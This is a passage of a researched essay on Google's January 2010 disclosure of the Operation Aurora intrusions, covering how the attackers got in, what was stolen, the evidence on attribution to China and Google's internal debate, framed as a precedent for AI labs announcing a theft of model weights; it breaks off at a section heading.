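# Google's 2010 disclosure of Operation Aurora as a precedent for announcing a theft of AI model weights

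## What companies said about intrusions before 2010

Operation Aurora was a series of intrusions in 2009 into Google and other large companies. The security company McAfee named it after a file path that its researchers found in the malware. Google disclosed the intrusions on 12 January 2010 in a blog post, *A new approach to China*. In it, David Drummond, the company's chief legal officer, wrote that an attack originating in China had led to the theft of Google's intellectual property, and that at least twenty other large companies had also been targeted. Victims of such thefts rarely disclosed them, so Google's decision is an early precedent for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, which now have to decide what to say, to whom and how soon if somebody steals their model weights.

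Google lost source code, whereas an AI lab would lose model weights. Source code is the human-readable text from which engineers build software. A thief can read it to learn how a product works or to look for flaws, but would need much more than the code to run a service like Google's. Model weights are the numbers that make up an AI model, set by a long and expensive training process. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

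Someone who steals source code or model weights takes a copy and leaves the original, so the owner may not notice the theft. Symantec, the largest maker of security software, investigated a breach of its network in 2006. It disclosed the breach only in 2012, after hackers revealed that they had the source code of several of its products. According to Reuters' *Scores of U.S. firms keep quiet about cyber-attacks* (2012), the company said it had not known in 2006 that the code had been stolen.

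### Why most victims kept quiet

Before 2010, most companies that found an intruder in their networks kept it to themselves. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, 15% of US businesses that detected a computer security incident in 2005 reported it to law enforcement, and 6% did so for cyber attacks. Victims of cyber theft went to the police more than half the time, but this did not make the theft public. The Computer Security Institute (2005), a professional body, found that reporting to law enforcement had been falling for years, mainly because organisations feared bad publicity. In the institute's 2008 survey, only about one in four respondents had contacted the authorities after a breach, and Dark Reading's *Data Breach?* reports that most respondents also doubted the authorities could help much.

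These surveys cover all kinds of computer crime, so they are at best a rough guide to what companies did when they suspected a foreign state. But the people who handled the serious cases also described little disclosure. Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, told a security conference in March 2010 that companies usually did not report attacks to the bureau, according to Dark Reading's *Voluntary Breach Disclosure Rare But Valuable* (2010). Shawn Henry, who had led the FBI's work on cyber crime, told Reuters that the bureau had 2,000 active cyber cases when he left in March 2012, and that the public had heard of only a handful.

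Companies kept quiet about intrusions largely for commercial reasons. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive (2011), which coordinated the US government's counterintelligence work, wrote that an announcement could damage a company's standing with investors, bankers, suppliers and customers. Accusing a foreign government could also offend future customers or business partners. NDTV (2013) reported that companies had also feared shareholder lawsuits and the anger of the Chinese government. Companies gained little from reporting intrusions privately. Kevin Mandia, whose firm Mandiant investigated breaches, told Dark Reading, "It's a lonely life as a victim." Firms that gave evidence to the authorities often never heard back.

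Companies also kept quiet because they knew too little about the intrusions. Many learned of a break-in only when FBI agents told them that their confidential data had turned up outside their networks. Others knew about the intruder but could not work out what he had taken, so they had little to announce. Security experts were therefore surprised by Google's disclosure, not by the attack, according to the Benton Institute's *Private Sector Keeps Mum on Cyber Attacks*.

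### What the law required

This silence was usually lawful. In 2002 California passed the first state breach law, which required businesses to tell residents when an unauthorised person had acquired their unencrypted personal information. *Data Security Breach Notification Laws* (Stevens, 2012) describes how other states copied the model, many of them requiring notice only where harm was likely. By December 2009, 45 states had such laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Information Security and Data Breach Notification Laws* (2010), but Congress had passed no comprehensive federal one.

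All of these state laws concerned personal information, so they did not require a company to disclose an intrusion in which only source code was copied. That helps explain why the best-known breaches of the decade involved consumer records. The data broker ChoicePoint disclosed in 2005 that it had exposed the details of 163,000 people, and the retailer TJX revealed in 2007 that intruders might have compromised 46.2 million payment cards.

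The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive oversimplified in October 2011 when it wrote that no legal requirement existed to report a loss of sensitive information or a remote intrusion, because companies with publicly traded shares had to disclose some incidents. That same month, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates those companies, explained how existing securities law applied to cyber incidents. The SEC's *CF Disclosure Guidance* (2011) said that no disclosure rule mentioned such incidents by name, but that companies already had to disclose material facts, meaning those that a reasonable investor would very likely consider important. One of its examples was a theft of intellectual property with effects reasonably likely to be material. The guidance created no new rule, so companies presumably had the same duty in 2009.

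In practice, companies had wide discretion under the test, because each one made the first judgement of materiality itself and a stolen copy has no obvious price. "All of the ambiguities stack the deck against disclosure," said Stewart Baker, a lawyer and former homeland security official, in Treasury & Risk's *Companies Keep Mum as Cyber Attacks Snare Deal Data* (2012). Dmitri Alperovitch, a founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, told Reuters of an extreme case in which a listed defence contractor lost its intellectual property to China. The contractor decided that the loss was not material because its only customer was the US government, which would never buy from China anyway. Alperovitch did not name the contractor, so outsiders cannot check the story. The contractor's reasoning, as he described it, counted only lost sales and ignored what the thief could do with the stolen property.

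### Four separate acts

Disclosing a breach involves at least four separate decisions, and a victim can make some of them without the others.

Notification means telling the people or companies directly affected so that they can protect themselves. They may include peer victims, which are other organisations hit by the same campaign. Notification can stay private. In early January 2010, before Google had announced anything, officials at Stanford University told Tenzin Seldon, a student and Tibetan activist, to contact Google because somebody had broken into her Gmail account. Helft and Markoff (2010, *In Rebuke of China, Focus Falls on Cybersecurity*) reported that she changed her password and let Google examine her laptop.

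Confidential reporting means telling a government body about an intrusion without telling the public. The Pentagon launched a scheme for this with its contractors in September 2007, then took a year to settle the legal terms for sharing information. In mid-2008 officials gave the chief executives of the biggest defence firms temporary security clearances and briefed them on successful attacks against their own companies, according to Nextgov's *Defense contractors receive classified information on hacker threats* (2009). Most other industries had nothing comparable. In March 2010 Howard Schmidt, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, said private companies still had no central point of contact for reporting attacks.

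Public disclosure means the victim tells the public it was broken into, whether or not it says who did it. TJX disclosed its intrusion without identifying the thieves. Attribution is the further step of saying who was behind an intrusion, and outsiders can take it without the victim's agreement.

In March 2009 researchers based in Canada published *Tracking GhostNet*, a study of a spy network that had infected computers around the world, before the victims had been notified. They named some of the victims, including the New York office of the accountants Deloitte & Touche and several embassies, and wrote that the organisations on the network were almost certainly unaware of it. According to the Citizen Lab's announcement of the study, the researchers withheld some technical details until they could reach the affected parties.

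### Four levels of attribution

"China did it" can mean several things, which need different evidence and carry different diplomatic weight. Attribution comes at four levels:

1. Country of origin. Drummond wrote in Google's post that the attack originated "from China", which describes where it came from and leaves open who ordered it.
2. State responsibility. In January 2010 the security firm VeriSign iDefense identified the Chinese government as the sponsor of the intrusions into Google, according to the Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive.
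3. A named unit or company. Analysts at the security firm Palo Alto Networks linked the Chinese contractor i-Soon to Poison Carp, a hacking group that targeted Tibetan and Uyghur networks, as Turquoise Roof's *Spyware-as-a-Service* recounts.
4. Named individuals. A US investigation of 1998, known as Solar Sunrise, led to the conviction of an Israeli citizen, Ehud Tenenbaum.

Identifying an intruder does not always establish whether a government was involved. In the Solar Sunrise case, investigators identified the culprit, but nobody proved that the Israeli security services had any part in it.

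Companies were poorly placed to get beyond the first level. Intruders could route an operation through hijacked computers in third countries, and unrelated groups shared the same tools, so companies could not identify anyone with certainty from an internet address or a piece of malware. The Office of the National Counterintelligence Executive judged that few companies could identify intruders at all. Even US intelligence agencies, which had far better means, had failed to tie many of the breaches at private firms to a state.

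The GhostNet investigation shows how careful researchers investigated intrusions a few months before Aurora. *Tracking GhostNet* (2009) was a report by the Information Warfare Monitor, a joint project of the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto and the SecDev Group, an Ottawa consultancy. The investigators first recorded network traffic at the Dalai Lama's office in Dharamsala, India, and saw an infected computer communicating with outside servers. They then discovered that the operators had left the web pages controlling four of these servers unsecured. They watched through those pages for two weeks and compiled a list of 1,295 infected computers in 103 countries, close to 30% of them in places such as foreign ministries, embassies and news organisations.

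The investigators wrote that the circumstantial evidence pointed most strongly to the Chinese state. The victims matched China's foreign policy concerns, especially Tibet and Taiwan, and several connections led back to Hainan, an island with a Chinese signals intelligence facility. But the investigators did not accuse the government. Criminals might have been collecting secrets to sell, patriotic hackers might have acted on their own, or another state might have used computers on Hainan as cover. Even coincidence was possible, since an infection could spread between diplomats by email. According to the Berkman Klein Center, the Chinese government denied any involvement.

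In *The snooping dragon*, a study of the same Tibetan case, the computer scientists Nagaraja and Anderson (2009) went further than the Canadian group and attributed the surveillance to "the agents of a nation state". A passage quoted by the weblog jmason.ie (2009) identifies them as agents of the Chinese government. Shishir Nagaraja had spent five days in Dharamsala helping with the GhostNet fieldwork, so the two teams shared at least part of their evidence. They seem to have disagreed mostly about how much proof is needed to accuse a government. Nagaraja and Anderson conceded that a capable individual could have mounted such an attack, which is close to the Canadian group's reason for holding back.

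### Google in China, 2006 to 2009

Google was an unusual victim because it already had a long-running dispute with the Chinese authorities. Until 2006 it served users in China from Google.com and did not censor the results itself, but the state filtered them on the country's main network links. This filtering disrupted the service. McLaughlin (2006) wrote in *Google in China*, a post on the company's blog, that Google.com was unreachable about 10% of the time and Google News was never available.

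On 25 January 2006 Google launched Google.cn, a Chinese-language search engine that it censored itself. The OpenNet Initiative, a research project on internet filtering, called this a policy shift that followed similar moves by Yahoo and Microsoft. The Independent found that, within minutes of the launch, a search for the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong left out scores of sites and led users to articles on Chinese government websites condemning the group.

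A former executive told Helft and Markoff that Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, all had doubts from the start about entering China, and that Brin, who had lived in the Soviet Union as a child, resisted most. Employees of Chinese descent and some sales executives argued for entering. The leaders were persuaded mainly by the argument that even a censored Google would give people in China more information than they had. Schmidt said on a visit that year that it would be "arrogant" to try to change the country's censorship laws.

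The arrangement nearly collapsed in 2008, when Chinese officials asked Google to censor Google.com, its English-language site, as well as Google.cn. Google refused, and the officials let the matter drop after the Beijing Olympics. Gandolfo (2021) writes in *This Day in History* that state media often attacked the company in those years over pornographic search results. Google was vague about 2009, and Drummond mentioned in his post only attempts "over the past year to further limit free speech on the web".

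Former executives said Google had reconsidered its presence in China many times before the intrusion. A company already thinking of leaving a market risks less by offending the government there, and few of the other targets were thinking of leaving.

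## How the 2009 intrusion worked and what was taken

The intruders entered Google through one employee's web browser, moved on to software developers' computers, and copied source code from the system where the developers stored it. Google published almost none of this. Drummond wrote in January 2010 that Google had detected the attack in mid-December, but he did not explain how the intruders got in. The fuller account comes from security companies that examined the malware and from an April 2010 New York Times article, which the Deccan Herald also carried. The article relied on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of Google's investigation for its account of events inside the company.

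### From an instant message to the source code

The intruders prepared for months, according to The Washington Times (2010). They used Facebook, LinkedIn and other social networks to study people with access to source code, then sent them messages that seemed to come from someone they knew. The campaign may have begun as early as April 2009, eight months before Google detected it, according to The New York Times' *Cyberattacks traced to Chinese schools* (2010).

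A Google employee in China clicked on a link in an instant message, which opened a malicious web page. The page exploited a zero-day in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser, a flaw that attackers were using before Microsoft issued a fix on 21 January 2010. McAfee's *More Details on "Operation Aurora"* describes the next steps. Code on the page made the computer download and run a program that installed a Trojan, a hidden program for controlling the machine remotely. The Trojan started up with the computer and contacted an outside server, through which the intruders could read, create and change information on the machine. George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology officer, told The Washington Times that firewalls gave little protection because the infected computer made the connection itself, from inside the company.

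Internet Explorer 8, then the newest version, had a memory protection on by default that blocked the only exploit McAfee knew of. The attacks Microsoft had seen targeted the much older version 6, according to eWeek's *McAfee Says Cyber-attack Details Point to IE Security Vulnerability*. The employee in China was presumably using an old browser.

From that computer the intruders reached the machines of a group of developers at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. They then took control of the group's repository, where programmers store source code and record changes to it. They seemed to know the developers' names already. In Dark Reading's *Spear-Phishing Attacks Out Of China Targeted Source Code, Intellectual Property*, James Mulvenon, a China specialist at a defence consultancy, mentioned reports that the attacks on Google and other companies combined inside help with outside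 hacking. But the intruders also had access to Moma, an internal directory of what each Google employee worked on, so they could have learned the names without an insider.

The intruders took less than two days to steal the code. They copied it to computers at Rackspace, a Texas hosting company that knew nothing about the transfer, and investigators could not tell where it went from there. Google learned of the theft quickly, but by then it could no longer recover the copy.

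Security companies disagreed about how skilled the intruders were. Kurtz called Aurora the largest and most sophisticated attack on specific corporations in years, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Evidence from Google attacks points to China* (2010). Ollmann, of the security firm Damballa, told Silicon UK that it was a common kind of botnet attack, meaning one run through a network of hijacked computers, and "more amateur than average". They differed partly because Ollmann looked at the malware and at how the intruders had arranged their control servers, while Kurtz was more impressed by the coordinated pursuit of intellectual property at chosen companies. Kurtz conceded that complex malware and zero-days often went together. Damballa's analysis weakens the argument, which several experts made that spring, that only a state could have managed the attack, but it does not rule out a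 state, because a capable team can use ordinary tools.

### Why the repositories were easy to rob

McAfee investigated the intrusions for several victims and published a paper on the victims' source code repositories in March 2010. Kurtz said in CRN's *RSA* that many companies guarded their financial systems closely but left their source code open to almost anyone already inside the network. An intruder who reached the repository could copy or alter the code. Most companies kept few logs of source code activity, he said in CIO's *Source code management weak spot Aurora attacks*. Without logs, a victim may never find out what an intruder copied or whether he changed anything.

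McAfee used Perforce, Google's repository software, as its example. McAfee's researchers found that Perforce sent passwords across the network unencrypted, let anonymous users create accounts, and ran with more privileges than it needed. Some later accounts attribute the intruders' access to these flaws. CNCF's *Operation Aurora*, an entry in a software foundation's catalogue of attacks, calls this the most likely explanation.

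The evidence for that explanation is thin. Perforce (2010) replied that McAfee had tested a trial version with the security features switched off, and had not established that the flaws played any part in the attacks. Perforce had an interest in saying so, but CIO also reported that the flaws had little to do with Aurora. CRN, however, understood Kurtz to say that they had helped the intruders. According to Perforce, McAfee's paper described intruders who took over employees' computers and then opened the repository as legitimate users. If so, fixing the flaws would probably not have kept them out, because the repository could not distinguish them from the developers. Tighter limits on what each developer could reach might have reduced the loss.

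### What the intruders took

The public learned of the losses in three stages, over more than three years.

Google's January 2010 post described a small loss of user data but did not identify the stolen intellectual property. The intruders had apparently got into two Gmail accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details such as the creation date, but not the content of any email. Google also reported that outsiders had routinely accessed the accounts of dozens of people who campaigned for human rights in China. It treated this as separate from its own breach because those outsiders had most likely tricked the users or infected their computers.

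In April 2010 The New York Times reported that the stolen property included the source code of Gaia, the system that checked users' passwords for almost all of Google's services. Gaia let people sign in once and move between email, business applications and other products. The intruders did not appear to have taken any Gmail passwords, but they could study the code for flaws that Google's engineers had missed. Kurtz was especially worried about access to a company's records of unfixed bugs, which he called "the pot of gold at the end of the rainbow". The intruders might also have meant to plant a back door in Gaia and let Google install it in its own data centres, but independent specialists thought this would have been remarkably difficult, particularly once Google was on the alert.

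Google added encryption to Gmail within hours of its announcement and tightened the security of its data centres. But it kept using Gaia, and IEEE Spectrum's *Attack on Google In January Supposedly Targeted Critical Password System* pointed out that some risk would remain unless the company rewrote the whole program, which was very unlikely. Outside experts could not say what harm the theft had done.

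The Gaia story has only one source, but it is probably broadly right. The source gave details that Google could easily have denied, such as the name of the directory and the route through Rackspace, but Google declined to comment. Rackspace had already confirmed in January that it was among the targets.

In May 2013 The Washington Post, citing former government officials, reported that the intruders had also reached a database of US surveillance orders (Schwartz, 2013, *Google Aurora Hack Was Chinese Counterespionage Operation*). The database listed the Gmail accounts that courts had allowed the authorities to monitor. A foreign intelligence service could have used it to learn which of its agents the FBI had discovered, then withdrawn them or destroyed evidence.

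This report is harder to assess than the one about Gaia. Fox Business' *China Hackers Targeted Spy Info in Google Attack* reported that it was unclear how much the intruders had learned from the database. One of the former officials cautioned that the operation might have been a ruse to feed false information to US intelligence. The officials may also have seen only part of the evidence, since the Post reported that Google and the Justice Department had argued for months over the department's request for logs of the breach. Google again declined to comment.

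Microsoft executive David Aucsmith at first seemed to confirm the story. He told a conference in April 2013 that the attackers had been looking for accounts "that we had lawful wiretap orders on", and that Microsoft believed this was their aim, at least in its own case. He later withdrew this, saying he had meant to describe what he had read about Aurora, not Microsoft's findings, according to iTnews' *Google hackers wanted intel on Chinese spook monitoring*. He had read that the intruders came in through a system Google had built to comply with search warrants. The security expert Bruce Schneier had made the same claim about Google in 2010, in very similar words, so Aucsmith may have been repeating him. His remarks therefore add no support to the former officials' account.

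Google's first statement remained accurate, but it didn't convey how serious the theft was. The term "intellectual property" included the Gaia code but didn't show how important the code was. Nothing in the statement covered the database of surveillance orders. Google may not have known about that loss in January 2010, or it may have left it out. US surveillance orders commonly require companies to keep them secret, so Google may have had no choice.

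### How many companies were hit

eWeek reported, citing iDefense, that Google traced the attack code to the drop servers, where the intruders collected what they stole, and determined that the attack had hit 33 other companies. Including Google, the total is 34, the number given in many later accounts.

In January, Google said that at least twenty other companies had been targeted, which was lower than iDefense's figure of 34, and that it was still notifying them. In a March post, Google (2010) put the number at more than twenty other US companies. The Washington Times reported 20 to 30 technology firms. These figures are compatible because Google gave a minimum. But the figure of 34 is second-hand, and Google had not adopted it two months after iDefense published it.

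Counts also depend on the definition of a victim. Google wrote that the other companies had been "targeted", which can include failed attempts. Investigators found different malware at different companies, so a count based on shared malware would differ from one based on shared servers. At one well-known Silicon Valley company, they found traces of intrusions more than two years old. iDefense also saw a connection with attacks on about 100 technology companies in July 2009. The code was different but the control servers were similar, and counting both waves as one campaign gives a much larger total. Most of the companies never acknowledged an attack, so outsiders could not check these numbers.

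Accounts also differ on how Google discovered the intrusion. Drummond wrote that Google detected an attack on its own systems and found the break-ins to activists' accounts while investigating. The Washington Times reported the reverse order, in which a Chinese activist in New York first told Google that someone else was using his account, and the company then traced the intruder to Taiwan. Google's account is first-hand, while The Washington Times gave no source for its version.

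### Who did it

The public evidence that the intrusion came from China is fairly strong, but the evidence that the Chinese government ordered it is weaker, mainly because the people who asserted this did not publish their reasons.

The best technical clue to who wrote the malware is in its code. In an analysis now on Sophos's website, the security firm SecureWorks reported that Hydraq, the Trojan the intruders used, had an unusual routine for calculating a checksum, a short number that reveals errors in copied data. The routine came from a Chinese-language paper on programming small electronic devices, and almost every web page that discussed it was in Chinese. Another firm, HBGary, also traced the routine to China, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Aurora malware investigated*. The programmer could therefore probably read Chinese.

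That does not identify the people who used the program. HBGary found that many of the attacks had used one small company's internet address service, but wrote that this did not show the owner was directly involved. In February 2010 the journalist Joseph Menn reported that US analysts believed they had identified the Chinese author of the critical code, which would make it far harder for Beijing to deny involvement. A writer on CircleID replied in *Closing in on the Google Hackers* (2010) that hacking tools were by then good enough for people without state backing. The objection is reasonable, because even a correctly identified author might have had no part in the intrusion.

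Investigators first traced the connections to servers in Taiwan. In February 2010 The New York Times reported that they had traced them further, to Shanghai Jiaotong University, which has one of China's leading computer science programmes, and to Lanxiang Vocational School in Shandong province. A US military contractor that had suffered the same attacks suspected a link to a particular class at Lanxiang, taught by a Ukrainian professor.

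Both schools denied involvement. A Jiaotong spokesperson objected that the newspaper had relied "simply on an IP address", the number that identifies an internet connection, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese schools deny link to Google attack* (2010). Lanxiang's Communist Party chief said the school had never employed a foreign teacher and had no relationship with the military. But a dean at Lanxiang had told The New York Times that the military recruited four or five of his students each year. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the report groundless, according to Tech Wire Asia's *China rejects report schools linked to hacking* (2010).

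Jiaotong's objection has some merit. One of its professors said that students there often hacked foreign websites, but also that outsiders often hijacked the university's addresses. Analysts who accepted the trail disagreed about what it meant. Some thought the vocational school was cover for a government operation, while others suspected that a third country had laid a false trail or that criminals were stealing secrets to sell. The trail is some evidence of a Chinese origin, but it cannot establish who gave the orders.

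iDefense accused the Chinese government in January 2010 but did not publish the evidence. LinuxSecurity's *Google hack hit 33 other companies* quotes a statement saying that iDefense relied on two anonymous sources in defence contracting and intelligence consulting. The sources said the attacking addresses and the drop server belonged to a single entity, made up of "agents of the Chinese state or proxies thereof".

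Days later iDefense withdrew a different claim, that the intruders had probably got in through PDF files that exploited a flaw in Adobe's software. It had found no confirmed case of this, according to iTnews' *iDefense retracts claims made on Adobe's involvement in cyber attacks*. The retraction did not cover the accusation against China, but the PDF claim had also come from unnamed sources, so the mistake is a reason to put less trust in iDefense's other claims. An unnamed Obama administration official later told The Washington Times that the government could link the attack to Chinese state bodies "with some confidence", but also withheld the details.

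The most specific accusation comes from a leaked diplomatic cable, but it is also the weakest evidence. In early 2010 the US embassy in Beijing reported that, according to a well-placed contact, members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, had directed the intrusion. The cable named Li Changchun, the senior propaganda official, and Zhou Yongkang, the security chief. According to NDTV's *Cables discuss vast hacking by a China that fears the web*, The New York Times interviewed the contact after WikiLeaks published the cable, and he denied having made the claim. He said that Li had led a campaign against Google's business in China but, as far as he knew, had no role in the hacking. An earlier cable describes that campaign and Li's grievance against Google, but does not connect him to the intrusion. It says Li had found search results critical of himself on Google.com and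 ordered three state telecommunications companies to stop dealing with Google.

The choice of targets is a better argument for state involvement. Criminals could sell source code, but a government has far more use than they do for the emails of human rights activists or a list of accounts under FBI surveillance. Help Net Security suggested that the intruders wanted money and broke into the Gmail accounts to mislead investigators. That is possible, but if the officials who spoke to The Washington Post were right about the intruders' interest in surveillance orders, it would not explain that interest.

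In September 2012, *The Elderwood Project*, by the Symantec researchers O'Gorman and McDonald, connected Aurora to a longer campaign. The group behind it had used eight zero-days since the attack on Google, counting the Internet Explorer flaw from 2009. Most of its targets were suppliers to defence companies, followed by human rights organisations. The paper argued that only a large criminal organisation, a state or attackers with a state's support had the resources to gather and analyse so much stolen material.

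Symantec's evidence links the 2012 attacks to one another more firmly than to Aurora. Several of the 2012 attacks shared control servers and a Flash file, but the technical link it describes to Hydraq is a matching method of disguising code. Researchers at the security firm RSA, who had tracked some of the same attacks, rejected the connection. They told SecurityWeek (*RSA*) that anyone could find such tools online, and that there was too little proof of China's involvement even in the later attacks. Krebs on Security (2012), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, considered RSA's and Symantec's findings together and found "multiple, strong connections" to Aurora. Even if Krebs and Symantec are right, they tied the theft at Google to a persistent and well-funded group without showing who funded the group.

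## What Google announced in January 2010, and why

In Google's post of 12 January 2010, Drummond described an attack "originating from China" but did not accuse the Chinese government of the theft, though many people remember Google doing so. He mentioned the government only once, as the body with which Google would discuss running an uncensored search engine.

### The contents of the post

Drummond began by noting that well-known organisations regularly face cyber attacks. He mentioned the theft of intellectual property in a single clause, then wrote that the incident had turned out to be "something quite different" from an ordinary security problem. He gave three reasons. The attackers had also targeted other large companies, in sectors including finance, media and chemicals. Google had evidence that one of the attackers' main aims was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights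 activists, though it believed they had failed. Google had also discovered that other activists' accounts were being monitored separately.

The second half of the post was about censorship. Drummond recalled that Google had promised in 2006 to reconsider its approach if it could not achieve its aims in China. He said the company was no longer willing to censor Google.cn. Over the next few weeks, it would ask the Chinese government whether it could legally run an unfiltered search engine there. If not, it might have to close Google.cn and perhaps its Chinese offices.

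Google left out most of what another company would have needed to find the same intruders. It did not say what they had stolen (the theft of the Gaia code became public only in April), how they had got in, or which other companies they had attacked. It published no indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as domain names and file fingerprints) that others could have used to check their own networks. Krebs on Security noted the same day that Google had not explained the method and had only warned users about links in instant messages and emails.

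Google also advised people to install security software and update their web browsers, but it did not mention the flaw in Internet Explorer. Microsoft had no fix for the flaw yet, so describing it might have helped other attackers. Google did not name the other companies either. It was still notifying them, and naming them would have taken away their choice of whether to go public.

### The implied accusation

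Readers could still tell that Google suspected the Chinese government, because it had responded to the break-in by refusing to follow China's censorship rules, which would have made little sense if it suspected ordinary criminals. Drummond connected the two issues when he wrote that the attacks and the surveillance, "combined with" new limits on free speech, had led Google to review its business in China. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, highlighted this connection in its first comments on the announcement.

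Nart Villeneuve, who had worked on the GhostNet investigation, explained the link between censorship and hacking in *Google's New Approach* (Villeneuve, 2010). He wrote that China's web filters were crude and that skilled users could get around them. Their main effect was to remind everyone else which content to avoid. People involved in politics also faced surveillance and targeted attacks. On this view, a government that censored the web also had a motive to break into activists' email. But Villeneuve called the government's responsibility for the attack on Google "unclear".

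Drummond's post linked to Villeneuve's blog and to a report to Congress by a US commission on relations with China. Schmidt came closer to an accusation a few days later. In *A Conversation With Google's Chairman and CEO* (Zakaria, 2010), he said that Google had no clear evidence of who was monitoring the activists, "but you can draw your own conclusions."

People inside Google seem to have believed more than the company published. The journalist Steven Levy reported in an extract from *In the Plex*, his book about Google, that the attack's sophistication and choice of targets pointed to the Chinese government as an instigator or participant (Fortune, 2011). The journalist Shane Harris went further in *Google's secret NSA alliance* (Harris, 2014), an extract from his book *@War*, writing that Google seemed certain the government was responsible. US officials wanted indisputable evidence before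 they accused China, and their analysts were not sure that Google's material was good enough. Google therefore probably chose its wording deliberately, publishing the claim it could defend, that the attack came from China, and leaving readers to infer the government's involvement.

Google was similarly careful in 2011. When it announced another attack on Gmail users that June, it said only that the attack appeared to originate in China, according to the Taipei Times (2011).

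Google later helped spread the mistaken memory. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, described Aurora in a speech as "an attack attributed to the Chinese government", without saying who had attributed it (Walker, 2022). In *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online*, its introduction to the 2022 documentary series *Hacking Google*, the company wrote that in 2010 it had announced "a sophisticated nation-state attack", a phrase that does not appear in the 2010 post.

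By 2022 Google may have had better grounds for this description. According to Harris, Brin received a temporary security clearance soon after the announcement and attended a classified briefing on the attack. Government analysts had concluded that a unit of the People's Liberation Army, China's military, directed it. Harris gives no source for this conclusion, and the analysts' evidence is not public. The briefing came too late to affect what Google wrote on 12 January.

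### From detection to publication

Google disclosed the attack 29 days after detecting it. The detection date, 14 December 2009, comes from the documentary *Hacking Google*, according to Android Authority's *Here are the craziest stories from the new Hacking Google documentary* (2022). Heather Adkins, then Google's information security manager, and her colleagues set up a war room, which soon grew from one conference room to an entire building. Google brought in security staff from around the world and collected hard drives from across its campus to examine. To remove the intruder, it eventually cut every employee off from the network and reset all passwords.

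*Google rules* (MacKinnon, 2010) reports that the attack lasted into early January. Google was therefore still fighting it for part of the four weeks, and an earlier announcement could have warned the intruder that Google was watching.

Google also used the time to find out who else was affected. A former senior intelligence official told Harris that Google traced the stolen data to Taiwan and "broke in to the server" there, which carried some legal risk. Google shared what it learned about the other intrusions with the affected companies and with US law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

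American officials then decided not to publicise the findings. Harris writes that they considered relations with China too fragile and the risk of conflict too high. Google decided to act by itself. Company executives had been privately urging the government to expose Chinese spying for four years, and they had reason to doubt that it ever would.

Google had begun to warn individuals before it published anything. It confirmed to Helft and Markoff that it had been in touch with Tenzin Seldon, the Stanford student, but would not say whether it had contacted other activists. It was still notifying companies on 12 January. Adobe, a software maker, had learned on 2 January of an attack on its network, but did not say how it found out.

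The last steps toward the announcement took three days. According to Levy, Google's top executives reached their decision on Sunday 10 January. On Monday they told a wider group of executives about the plan, Jessica Vascellaro reported in *A Heated Debate at the Top* (The Wall Street Journal, 2010). That evening an aide found James Steinberg, the deputy secretary of state, at a cocktail party in Washington and told him that Google was about to make a public statement. On Wednesday the White House press secretary confirmed that Google had briefed the White House on its decision, but the published accounts do not give the date of the briefing.

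The post is stamped 3 p.m. on Tuesday, California time. Eleven minutes later a State Department official emailed the text to Jake Sullivan, an aide to Secretary of State Hillary Clinton. The department later released the exchange, titled *Google to Pull Out of China* (Sullivan, 2015). The subject line mentions the possible withdrawal but not the theft or the twenty other companies. Google made sure the post would get attention by announcing the theft and the possible withdrawal together, but much of that attention went to its future in China.

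To protect its staff in China, Google kept them out of the decision. Vascellaro reports that the founders feared retaliation, so they agreed to state in the post that executives in the United States had acted "without the knowledge or involvement" of employees in China. Most of the China team heard only a few minutes before publication, though Levy writes that none had any warning. Bau (2010), a colleague outside China, wrote on his website that he hoped his colleagues in Shanghai would not face the same situation as executives of the mining company Rio Tinto. Chinese authorities had detained several of that company's staff the year before.

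The secrecy was hard on the people it was meant to protect. Many learned the news when frantic colleagues woke them, and they arrived at the office in shock. The next day, Brin and other executives tried to explain the decision by teleconference. Julie Zhu, who handled relations with the government, told the executives they should have kept fighting.

The Chinese government also learned of the decision from the announcement. In their book *How Google Works*, Schmidt and his colleague Jonathan Rosenberg recalled that officials rang Google's Beijing office that morning to ask whether it was a joke. "Everyone just leaves quietly," one official said, according to NBC News' *Lessons Learned from Google's Attempts into Asian Markets*. Schmidt told Newsweek that Google had chosen to announce first and negotiate afterwards because it did not want to keep secrets.

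### What Google's leaders disagreed about

Google's leaders had to decide whether to disclose the attack and whether to keep censoring. The sources describe a fierce argument about censorship but very little argument about disclosure. One person familiar with the discussions told Vascellaro that Schmidt, Page and Brin all agreed to make the attack public. They wanted to break with what they saw as a "conspiratorial culture" in which companies kept quiet about such attacks. Rachel Whetstone, who ran policy and communications, then wrote several versions of a statement and showed them to the three men.

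Brin pushed hardest for an end to censorship. According to Levy, he cared much less about the stolen intellectual property than about the possibility that a repressive government had used Google to identify and silence its critics. He and others had wanted to stop censoring since 2008, and he told his fellow executives that if they disagreed, they were supporting evil. Levy also heard, from a source without first-hand knowledge, that Brin had threatened to resign. Brin said through a spokesperson that he did not recall doing so and thought it unlikely.

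Brin explained his reasons in two interviews that March. He told The Wall Street Journal (2010) that Chinese censorship and surveillance of dissidents reminded him of the Soviet Union, where police had visited his family's home after his parents decided to emigrate. He said that censorship in China had worsened after the 2008 Olympics and that the attack was the "straw that broke the camel's back". In the other interview, published as Salon's *Google on China* (2010), he said that he opposed particular policies and that this was "not an anti-government stance".

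Schmidt wanted to stay in China, arguing, as he long had, that doing business there was moral because it could help to open the country up. Page sided with Brin, and Schmidt unhappily accepted the result. *Did the China decision mark the beginning of the end* (Weintraub, 2011) reports the writer Ken Auletta's view that the defeat was a turning point in Schmidt's decision to step down as chief executive a year later.

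Schmidt nevertheless defended the policy. On 21 January he told investors that Google still followed Chinese law and censored its results, but would soon make changes, according to *Google CEO Defends Stance on China* (Schwartz, 2010). A few days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that he did not want to close the Chinese operation, eWeek reported. So the announcement had not committed Google to leaving China, which suited Schmidt because he had argued for staying.

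### The reasons Google gave

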